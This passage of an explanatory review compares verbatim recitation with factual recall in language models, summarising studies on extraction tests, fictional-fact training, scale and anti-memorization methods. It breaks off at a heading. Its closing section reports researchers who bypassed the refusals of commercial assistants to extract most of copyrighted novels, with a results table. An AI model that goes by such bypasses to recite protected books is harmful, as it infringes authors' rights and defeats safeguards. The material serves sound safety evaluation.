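| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 41.9 |

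Among models that had only been pretrained, Chen and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between how much a model recited and how many questions it answered, so an extraction test might be a reasonable substitute for a test of factual recall in those models. The correlation does not hold once developers have worked on a model's behaviour. Llama 3 70B Instruct, which was fine-tuned to follow instructions, recited as rarely as the much smaller 8B model but scored 30.2 on the questions, against 18.6 for the 8B model. GPT-4 Turbo recited a fifth as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo but answered more questions correctly.

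The filter gives the clearest contrast between reciting a text and knowing what it says. As the model generates text, the filter rejects any token that would complete a run of words from a protected book. Literal copying by Llama 3 70B fell by 94 per cent, while factual recall and non-literal copying barely changed. The correct answers to the factual questions averaged fewer than three words, so they would rarely trigger the filter. A company can therefore nearly eliminate recitation without removing any knowledge, and an outsider who saw only the extraction score could not tell that the knowledge remained.

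The event scores are less reliable than the others. When human annotators checked a sample, they agreed with only 68 per cent of the events the software detected. The reference lists are also based on published study guides, so a model may have learned a plot from a guide rather than from the novel.

### FictionalQA and its invented events

Popular novels are a poor test of whether a model learned a fact from one document, because so many other texts describe them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They had GPT-4o write 100 short premises for fictional events, then expand each one into a structured sheet of people, places, dates and reasons. From each sheet, GPT-4o wrote 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. One of the events involves a "Ring of Silence Protocol",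 first tested at Lake Ypsilon.

GPT-4o also wrote five questions about each of the 1,500 documents, then attempted each question with and without the document. The researchers kept only the questions it could not answer without the document and removed duplicates, which left 3,036. A model that answers these correctly in its own words almost certainly learned the answers from the invented documents.

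Kirchenbauer and colleagues fine-tuned several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture in which 5 per cent of the samples came from the fictional documents and the rest from ordinary web pages. They had also tried 50 and 100 per cent, but those models began memorizing the text immediately, without visibly learning anything more general first. Even at 5 per cent, the strongest models could eventually complete the last 50 tokens of every training document word for word. They were not guessing these endings, because the exact-match rate on documents held back from training stayed near zero throughout.

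Accuracy on the questions rose in all the models, most of all in the larger ones, well before the strongest had memorized every ending. The researchers converted the questions to multiple choice with four options and tracked accuracy over the first 500 training steps, which was fewer than five passes through the documents. Over the same period the models got better at predicting the held-back documents. With further repetition they got worse at this, even as their predictions of the training documents approached perfection. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the conditions that favour verbatim memorization may not be the ones that favour learning facts.

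The contrast was even sharper for the structured sheets, which listed names, places and dates. Models that trained only on the sheets soon predicted them almost perfectly, but they improved least on the questions. The experiment can't separate the effect of the list format from the effects of heavy repetition and too little variety. There were only 100 sheets, and the researchers kept the 5 per cent share fixed, so the models saw each sheet far more often than they would have seen any one article.

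The question scores have a more serious problem, because they rose almost as much for events the model could not have learned about. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 31.9 to 45.3 per cent on questions about events in its training data, and from 30.5 to 43.4 per cent on questions about events the researchers had left out entirely. Only about half a percentage point of the 13-point improvement was specific to the events it had trained on. Training on web pages alone produced no such gain, so something in the fictional documents was responsible. The researchers' best explanation is that the model mostly learned what answers in this invented world tend to look like.

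The multiple-choice format made this kind of guessing easier because some wrong options were absurd. For example, "Western and Eastern" appeared among the options for nearly a third of the questions, including one that asked who had discovered a phenomenon. The screening had removed questions that GPT-4o could answer unaided, but a model could still eliminate bad options in the rest. *FictionalQA* is therefore weak evidence that the models learned particular facts they could not recite, though it is good evidence that memorizing text and learning from it more generally happen at different stages of training. It also shows that question tests need a matched comparison as much as extraction tests do.

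### Facts that depend on how someone asks

A model can complete the sentence that states a fact and still fail to give the fact when asked another way. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, using invented countries and capitals. They trained two copies of Pythia 410M, a small model. One copy first trained on a set of capitals written only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), while the other trained on the same capitals written as statements and in four other forms, such as questions and instructions. Both copies then trained on new capitals, all written as plain statements.

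Both models could complete the new statements more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked for the same capitals in the form of a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which neither model had seen in training. The model with varied early training gave the right capital in 97.7 per cent of cases. The model that had seen only statements never did, even with four times as much training on the new facts. Models that had practised the other forms on currencies, or even on capitals paired with the wrong countries, could also retrieve many of the new capitals later.

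Despite the zero, the model had stored the facts in its weights, but it could produce them only when prompted with wording that resembled its training text. Changing the end of the list entry from a colon to "is" recovered most of the capitals. Jang and colleagues also recovered them by replacing the model's internal state just before the answer with the state that the original sentence produced.

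These were small models, up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and their training was unusually narrow. A commercial assistant has seen questions in many forms, so it is more like the model with varied early training and should rarely fail as completely. It may still fail on unfamiliar names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same facts while changing only the name used for the person or thing. Pythia 12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test, 23.7 per cent of question pairs that differed only in the name had one right and one wrong answer.

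Small differences in the spelling and punctuation of a name had little effect on the models' answers. Aliases and abbreviations had a much larger effect, and even the strongest models were not fully consistent. A less standard name sometimes worked better. Pythia 12B got a footballer's sport wrong when given his full name, José García Castro, but right when given his nickname, Pepillo II. Chemicals, genes and software flaws often have several names too, so a tester who uses only one name for each may underestimate what a model knows.

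### Learning from paraphrases and explanations

Facts on the internet usually appear more than once. An influential paper leads to tutorials, forum answers and textbook chapters that explain the same ideas differently. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of these kinds of text. They continued training existing models on different versions of 36 computer science papers, legal opinions and medical case reports that the models had not been trained on before. Some models were trained on repeated copies of the originals, others on the originals and nine paraphrases of each, and others on blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages based on the originals. The total amount of text about the documents was the same for every model.

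In one experiment with OLMo 2 7B, the researchers matched the original pretraining conditions as closely as they could. Repeating the original document raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about its facts from 34.3 to 37.2 per cent, and adding paraphrases gave 37.5 per cent. The model that trained only on the explanatory versions, and never saw the original document, reached 42.3 per cent. On questions that required combining facts from the document, it scored 50.9 per cent, compared with 42.1 per cent for the model that saw only the original.

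The ranking reversed when Lee and colleagues tested the models' memory for wording. They had the models complete a statement with a phrase taken from the original document, and the model trained on the original gave the correct phrase a higher probability than the model trained only on explanations. A tester who judged by wording would have picked the wrong model as the more knowledgeable. The experiment compares memory for wording with factual recall after closely matched training, though it was not a standard extraction test because the statements were rewritten sentences.

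A language model wrote the explanations, and it might have added knowledge of its own. The evidence suggests this was not the main cause of the benefit. The researchers repeated the experiment with 11 different set-ups for writing the explanations, and the one with the least knowledge of the subject produced the best results. The benefit was slight when the model being trained had 1 billion parameters, and it grew with model size up to 32 billion, the largest tested.

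Paraphrases alone have a more variable effect. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which adding paraphrases raised recall of biographical facts from 9.7 to 96.6 per cent, and another by Chang and colleagues in which paraphrasing made fact learning worse. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, the number of training samples the model processes before each weight update. With small batches, a model trained repeatedly on the same text overfits to it after about 20 exposures, and paraphrases delay this. Large batches contain more unrelated text, which also delays overfitting, so paraphrases add little.

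### Changing how much a model recites

Some training methods are designed to prevent recitation. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduced goldfish loss, which leaves out a fixed selection of tokens when calculating how to adjust the weights. The model still reads those tokens, but it never learns to predict them from that passage, so it has to guess them when it tries to recite it. If training skips 2 per cent of tokens, a 500-token suffix contains ten skipped tokens. Even if the model has a 50 per cent chance of guessing each one and is certain of every other token, it will reproduce the full suffix only about once in a thousand attempts.

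*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested this on books from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright texts. After 128 exposures, a normally trained model with 8 billion parameters had ROUGE-L scores above 0.95 on most passages. With goldfish loss, the scores stayed below 0.4 and performance on general benchmarks was about the same. Those benchmarks don't test knowledge of the books, so the result leaves open how much of their content the model learned. Near-duplicates can also weaken the method. According to *Apertus*, which used it, the preceding 50 tokens determine whether a token is skipped, so a small difference between copies can change which tokens are skipped and let the model learn from one copy what it missed in another.

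Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", can reduce recitation as a side effect. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained students to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and compared them with models of the same size trained in the ordinary way on the same web pages. The Pythia student recited 0.07 per cent of the training passages, compared with 0.17 per cent for the ordinary model. For OLMo 2, the figures were 0.09 and 0.40 per cent. The students were also slightly to considerably better at predicting unseen web pages. The Pythia student memorized only 18 of the 1,955 passages that its teacher had memorized and the ordinary model had not.

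Recitation can therefore fall by more than half while a model becomes more useful in at least one sense. But predicting web text is a broad measure, and the researchers did not test the students on the facts in those 1,955 passages. Another of their results suggests that recitation is a poor guide to what a model has learned overall. They trained small Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models on identical data, and no two of them memorized the same passage. The models are unlikely to have learned entirely different facts.

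Other experiments link recitation and factual recall more closely. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes an edit that removes the parts of a model's weights that mainly support recitation. The edited models recited far less, and they also got worse at arithmetic and at answering factual questions from memory. They mostly kept their ability to answer questions about a text supplied in the prompt. Recitation and recall seem to depend on some of the same weights, so a method that damages those weights would reduce both. The decline in arithmetic suggests that the edit damages more than what a model has retained from particular documents.

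Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Decoder at Scale* that recitation and task performance can also rise together. They trained a "memory" model on biology data and blended its predictions with those of an unchanged main model. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size as the memory model on the same data in the ordinary way. Given the task and the first eight tokens of a training answer, the memory model reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7 per cent of cases and the ordinary model in 42.4 per cent. They then attached each to a main model and tested the combination on a biology benchmark. With a main model of 1.7 billion parameters, the combination scored 23.2 with the memory model and 13.0 with the ordinary model. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 20.0 and 11.3.

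The link may be partly due to format. The benchmark belongs to the same collection as the training data, and its answers use stock phrases, such as saying that a certain code "identifies the enzyme's function". A model that has learned these phrases will do better at reciting training answers and may do better on new questions of the same kind. Sixteen tokens are also few enough for some of the matches to be predictable.

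### What one result implies about the other

A model that recites a passage reveals the facts in it, but it may not be able to recall them when asked in another way. This happened with the small models that could produce each capital only as the end of a sentence. A modern assistant that can recite a clear statement of a simple fact can probably answer a direct question about it, but none of these experiments gives reason to expect that it can also use the fact to solve a problem.

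It is much less safe to infer that a model can recite a text just because it knows what the text says. The model that did best on Lee and colleagues' questions had never seen the original documents, so it had no memorized original to recite. Good answers about a document are evidence that it was in the training data only if the tester knows, as in *FictionalQA*, that the answers couldn't have come from anywhere else, and has also ruled out lucky guesses.

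For claims about safety, the most important point is that a model's failure to recite a text doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge in it. A filter, fine-tuning or a different training method can make recitation rare in a model that still answers questions well. Extraction scores are more informative about models that nobody has tried to stop from reciting, because in CopyBench those that recited more also tended to recall more. A developer who has tried to remove a hazardous document from a model can't rely on that correlation and needs to ask the model about the content directly, in several forms and under several names.

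## How model size and repetition affect recitation and factual recall

In CopyBench, the pretrained models that recited more of a novel also answered more questions about it. Size alone could produce that correlation, since larger models do better at both. But a safety assessor needs to know what a model recalls from particular documents. An extraction score for one document reliably indicates factual recall only if both depend in the same way on how often the document, or its content, appears in the training data.

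### The log-linear pattern in recitation

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) provided the first comprehensive measurements of how recitation changes with scale. The researchers tested GPT-Neo, a family of open-weight models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models had trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. Very few passages in the Pile have hundreds of copies, so a random sample would have shown little about the effect of repetition. The researchers instead chose about 500,000 passages with a wide range of lengths and numbers of copies, and applied the standard greedy test.

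Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages extracted by about 19 percentage points. The number of copies in the training data had a similar effect. The models rarely recited passages that had only a few copies, and the rate kept rising up to about 900 copies, the most in the sample. Longer prefixes also raised the rate, from 33 per cent with 50 tokens to 65 per cent with 450 for the 6-billion-parameter model. A longer prefix lets the tester find more of the memorized text without changing how much the model has memorized.

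Larger models are also better at guessing, so Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, a similar family of models trained on different web text. The largest GPT-2 model completed about 6 per cent of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent. Larger GPT-2 models did barely better than smaller ones, so better guessing doesn't explain why larger GPT-Neo models complete more passages.

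All these rates greatly overstate how much of the Pile the models could recite, because they come from a sample full of heavily copied text. Using a random sample, the researchers estimated that the largest GPT-Neo model could recite at least 1 per cent of the Pile.

### Where the pattern breaks down

The same paper describes exceptions, including T5, a family of models trained to fill in words deleted from a text. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters reproduced only 3.5 per cent of passages with 100 copies, compared with 53.6 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size. T5 also reproduced passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than those with 159 to 196, because many passages in the first group were mostly blank space.

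OPT, another family of models, was trained on deduplicated data that partly overlapped with the Pile. Larger OPT models recited more, but even the 66-billion-parameter version recited a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which is about 500 times smaller. Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was due to careful data preparation or to different data. In either case, size predicts recitation much better within a family than between families.

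Removing duplicates has a limited effect, probably because it misses near-duplicates. Carlini and colleagues compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on ordinary web pages and the other on the same pages after software had deleted repeated strings of 50 tokens. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, this reduced the extraction rate from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent. It did not help with passages that had more than about 100. They suspect the software missed many slightly different versions of these, and Liu and colleagues later found the same problem in their own deletion experiments.

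The number of copies in these studies depended on what the web contained, and heavily copied text may differ from other text in many ways. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in *Hubble* by inserting passages into the training data between 0 and 256 times, with the number chosen at random. Their 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies to memorize a passage than their 1-billion-parameter models. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the inserted passages less well than models trained on 100 billion. A tester can therefore learn little from the number of copies without also knowing how much other text the model was trained on.

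Timing also mattered. The finished model had not retained the copies when they all appeared in the first quarter of training, but it memorized more when they all appeared in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, inserted sequences into the continued training of Pythia models and got a compatible result. Verbatim memorization required substantial repetition, and versions of a model from later in training memorized new sequences more readily than earlier versions.

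The number of copies that seems necessary for memorization depends on the test. In one of Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to measurably raise the probability the model gave it, but exact reproduction only began to increase at 16 copies.

Testers who rely on exact matches will also underestimate the effect of model size. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* compared three sizes of Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*. At the usual 0.1 per cent threshold, with up to five edits allowed, the model with 7 billion parameters had 240 extractable passages, the 13-billion model had 535, and the 70-billion model had 4,324. A log-linear trend through the first two figures would have predicted only about 1,300 for the largest model. An exact-match test would have missed 76 of the passages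 in the smallest model and 1,606 in the largest. In most of those 1,606 cases, the model could not have produced the exact suffix under top-40 sampling.

### Two hundred books in 14 models

Average rates hide large differences between documents. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. The researchers drew 100 of the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

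The researchers tested several generations of Llama and the research model Pythia, all trained on Books3. They also tested Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, and DeepSeek v1 67B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B, though it is unknown whether these three were trained on Books3. They measured each book's coverage with a sliding window, as in the test on *The Da Vinci Code*, but counted a passage only if its extraction probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is far higher than those that *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* later derived from unseen novels, so the study undercounts memorized text.

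Llama 3.1 70B memorized more than any other model, but it could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3 by this standard. Its coverage was below 2 per cent for most of the 200 books, but it covered about 96 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and essentially all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The table compares the Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. It gives the share of each book in passages with an extraction probability of at least 1, 10 or 50 per cent.

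| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

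All three models had trained on both books. On *Sandman Slim*, size made almost no difference, and at the highest threshold the smallest model scored slightly higher than the largest. On *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B had far higher coverage than Llama 1 65B, which is nearly as large. Newer versions of Llama generally memorized more than older ones of similar size. Coverage also differed between similar-sized models from different developers. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly chosen books, compared with 4 per cent for DeepSeek v1 67B and 6 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B.

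Some books were in between, and their scores depended heavily on prefix length. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prefixes. Coverage of other books stayed close to zero however long the prefix was.

Nobody fully understands why models memorize some books and not others, but repetition probably explains much of the difference. The seven largest models all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, and Cooper and colleagues confirmed that both contain famous quotations that many websites repeat. The only parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* that Phi 4 could reproduce were widely copied quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

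A book's popularity seems to affect memorization much less when the number of copies is fixed. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular out-of-copyright books equally often. Their smaller models memorized both kinds about equally well, and their larger ones did only slightly better on the popular books. Popular books may therefore be easy to extract mainly because so many people have copied their text. But these models were much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B and might not show an effect that appears only at larger sizes.

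### Factual recall and the number of documents

Researchers study factual recall by counting the training documents that support a fact, whatever their wording. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this for thousands of trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, their software counted every training document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The counts are rough. When the researchers checked 300 of the counted documents by hand, 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something relevant.

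Even so, the document counts predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 per cent of questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55 per cent of those with around 10,000. Larger models were also more accurate. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the full model was over four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters.

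People who could read the necessary background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves. To test cause and effect directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, then trained another after deleting all the relevant documents for a selection of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had only a few.

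For facts with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, although the paper's introduction mentions 10¹⁵. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, because both assume that developers change nothing except size.

A more recent study fits model size and the amount of training text into a single formula. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference for accuracy and relevance. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they estimated that

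quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how much the model has read about it. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. Quality is low for small models and obscure topics, rises fastest in the middle, and levels off near the top. The ratio of the two coefficients implies that a topic with a tenth as many publications needs a model about twice as large to reach the same score.

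The formula explains about 60 per cent of the variation between scores. Training accounts for some of the rest, since models with the same number of parameters differed in quality by up to 0.23. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B referenced correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The best model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic.

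Unlike most facts, however, a reference's title appears in nearly identical form in every bibliography that cites it, so recalling it is partly reciting a short string. The study doesn't show whether a model that can name a paper can also recall what the paper found, and it doesn't test whether the same formula applies to procedures or numerical facts.

### How much a parameter can store

A model can't retain all of its training text, and researchers have tried to measure the limit in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences. These contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. As the researchers added more sequences, the total amount memorized levelled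 off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Models trained on ordinary text memorized individual passages until they reached their capacity. With more data, they retained less about particular passages and learned more about general patterns. The largest models in the study had 1.5 billion parameters. If capacity per parameter is the same at 8 billion parameters, a model of that size can store about 29 billion bits. Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about one bit for every 500 tokens.

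The estimate for factual knowledge is lower than the 3.6 bits per parameter estimated for random strings. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on controlled sets of simple facts, such as which city is the capital of a country, and found that the models could store 2 bits per parameter. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more factual knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual capacity to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models, treats 3.6 bits as a refinement of the 2-bit figure, although it comes from random strings rather than facts. A model may need more capacity to store a fact in a form it can use to answer questions than to store a random string it only has to continue.

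Capacity is also a poor guide to whether a model will learn a particular fact. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size and also depends on how many times the model trains on them. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, that work implies that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. Models see a rare fact from the web far fewer than 100 times in training.

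Memorizing a passage usually takes more information than memorizing a simple fact. A model that assigns a continuation probability p needs −log₂ p more bits of information to become certain of it. After quotations were removed from the unseen novels used to set memorization thresholds, even the most predictable 50-token suffixes had probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Becoming certain of such a suffix would take about 70 to 90 bits, while picking the correct year out of a thousand equally likely ones takes about 10. This rough comparison suggests why a model with limited capacity might retain the facts in a text but lose the wording.

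### Copies of a passage and statements of a fact

Repetition also affects recitation and factual recall differently. To recite a passage, a model has to learn a particular sequence of tokens, so only copies and near-copies of that sequence help much. Any document that states a fact can help the model learn it, so a news story, a textbook and a forum post can all contribute even if they share no sentences.

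Suppose that a large model's training data includes 200 websites that have copied the baker's description of the trembling custard word for word, along with the recipe before it. The data also includes 200 travel guides, local histories and articles about shipping that each mention once, in their own words, that an imaginary lighthouse first shone in 1874. The model would have a good chance of reciting the custard passage when given its opening. It might also be able to state how much water the recipe needs, but it could fail when asked in an unfamiliar way, because the figure appeared in only one form. The model could probably give the lighthouse's date in answer to many different questions. Yet it would probably be unable to recite any of the 200 documents that mention it, because each appeared only once.

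An extraction test would therefore detect that the model had memorized the recipe but miss what it knew about the lighthouse. A smaller model would do worse on both, but the test would show only the decline on the recipe. The contrast would be weaker if most of the lighthouse documents had copied the same sentence from an encyclopedia, because the model could then memorize that sentence too.

Wei and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this comparison, inserting invented biographies into training data. They trained some models on exact copies of each biography and others on different paraphrases. Given most of a biography, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 16 exact copies could fill in the missing detail almost every time, but it did much worse given only the person's name. When the biographies were repeated many times, the model trained on paraphrases answered these name-only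 questions more accurately than the model trained on exact copies. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that models learned more facts from explanations written in other words than from repeated copies of the original document.

But rewording does not always help. Wei and colleagues also inserted paraphrased questions and answers from a standard knowledge test, and the model still could not answer the original questions. A model may need to see a fact in many different contexts, or may find some kinds of fact harder to learn. Kandpal and colleagues' results can't show which explanation is right, because their counts treat 200 copies of one page the same as 200 independent documents.

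### Is verbatim memorization an overrated threat?

In *Position*, a paper on privacy, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue that researchers pay too much attention to recitation of pretraining data. Nearly half of the 1,322 papers on AI and privacy that they reviewed were about models leaking training data. They call the threat of recitation "overrated", especially for text that appears fewer than four times in training. Developers usually train on vast, varied collections of text and pass through them only a few times, so models retain little of most documents. Mireshghallah and Li see a greater risk in fine-tuning, which repeats a smaller set of data more often and may include users' conversations. They also point out that a model can leak the meaning of a text without its exact wording, which an exact-match test would miss.

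The evidence supports Mireshghallah and Li's claim about rare text. Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely recited passages with only a few copies, and most of the books in Cooper and colleagues' study had very low coverage. But Mireshghallah and Li extend their argument to copyright, and the book results are strong evidence against that extension, because a low average rate doesn't help the publisher of a book that a model can reproduce from beginning to end. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the opening characters of the first Harry Potter novel, Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly the entire book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1 to the original. The researchers used beam search and inserted a new chapter heading whenever the model tried to stop at the end of a chapter.

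Mireshghallah and Li's account of how training affects memorization is also doubtful. Huang and colleagues report that later versions of a model memorize inserted sequences more readily, but Mireshghallah and Li cite them for the claim that models memorize less late in training because they have become better at language. Given what Huang and colleagues found, better models may need fewer copies of a passage before they can recite it. Carlini and colleagues expected this and warned that much larger models would probably memorize text repeated only a handful of times.

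For hazardous knowledge, which texts a model can recite matters more than whether recitation is common. A model can recite a famous novel in full but almost none of the technical documents it was trained on.

### What this implies for specialist technical literature

None of these studies measured recitation and factual recall on the same specialist papers across a range of model sizes, so what follows is inference. A typical research paper may appear in training data only a few times, perhaps as a preprint, a journal article and a copy in a university archive. People rarely post its paragraphs on other websites the way they post quotations from novels. Most models therefore shouldn't be able to recite it, and a larger model may score no better than a smaller one on an extraction test.

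Factual recall should depend on how widely others have discussed the paper's contents. If reviews, textbooks and later papers restate a result, a model can learn it from all of them, and larger models should learn more such results. In Smith and colleagues' study, 30 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's references were fully correct, compared with 72 per cent for the 405-billion-parameter version. If knowledge of technical content grows with model size at all like this, extraction scores could stay near zero while a model becomes much more knowledgeable.

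If a detail appears in only one obscure paper, a model will probably be unable to recite the passage or recall the detail, because the training data contains so little support for either. Tests of recitation and recall would then agree, although a developer could change the result by training repeatedly on scientific papers or by saving them for the end of training.

Some technical text is also heavily copied. Carlini and colleagues found that even the smallest GPT-Neo model could recite certain code snippets and software licences. Extraction tests may therefore reveal more about widely reused code than about laboratory research, but the most copied text may be boilerplate that is useless to an attacker.

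Both tests measure only what a model has stored in its weights. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, most of all for rare facts. A model that scores low on both tests because it remembers almost nothing from an obscure paper may still answer questions about that paper once a user or a search tool supplies the text.

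## What safety training hides in a model's memory

A commercial assistant can score zero on an extraction test even if its weights contain most of the text. Part of the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, usually called safety training, teaches it to decline some requests, including requests to recite copyrighted books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, explain that the standard test generally fails on such models. A chatbot given the first half of a passage tends not to continue with the second half, even if it has memorized it.

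A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. To recite a passage, a model has to start reciting and then continue correctly:

P(recites) = P(starts) × P(continues correctly | has started)

Suppose a pretrained model starts reciting a passage in half of all attempts and, once started, continues correctly 80 per cent of the time, so that it recites the whole passage in 40 per cent of attempts. If safety training cuts the chance of starting to one in a million and changes nothing else, the model will recite the passage less than once in a million attempts, and any ordinary test will find nothing. The model will still continue correctly 80 per cent of the time once it starts, because it has the passage memorized as before, so anything that makes it more likely to start will bring the text back.

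### Harry Potter in four commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. In the main experiments, the only text they supplied from each book was a short piece of its opening. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage (words) | Complied with the opening request |
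|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | Only after a bypass |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | Yes |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | Only after a bypass |

Newer models have since superseded all four, so these figures don't describe current products.

To score each model, software looked for runs of words that appeared in the same order in the book and in the model's output, and joined neighbouring runs if only a few words separated them. It then applied a strict cutoff, discarding every passage with fewer than 100 matching words, where the usual minimum is about 37. The score is the number of remaining matching words divided by the book's length. It misses some text that a model recites out of order, so the true shares may be higher. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training data for all four models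 ended, and none could continue even its opening.

Gemini and Grok complied with the opening request without any bypass, but both still had some safeguards. Google's service has a filter against reciting copyrighted text, which cut off some of Gemini's later responses in early trials. Grok refused to continue partway through *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

GPT-4.1's score of 4.0 per cent amounts to about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more in a more intensive test, which also supplied more text from the books. They note that a refusal shows only that their procedure failed, and that GPT-4.1 may have memorized much more than it produced. Gemini's score also varied widely with the settings used to generate text. The researchers tuned these settings separately for each model, so they warn against using the results to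 rank the models. The main extraction run cost $1.37 for GPT-4.1 and about $120 for Claude.

Claude produced nearly all of four books, including *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Frankenstein*. The models produced much less of most of the other books, usually 10 per cent or under. None could get past the opening of the novel *The Duchess War*.

Some output that scored zero was still related to the book. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, yet its text followed the opening scene, with the same characters and a similar pale figure emerging from the trees. Ahmed and colleagues saw this kind of overlap in the output of all four models but did not measure it systematically.

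### Further training on other authors' novels

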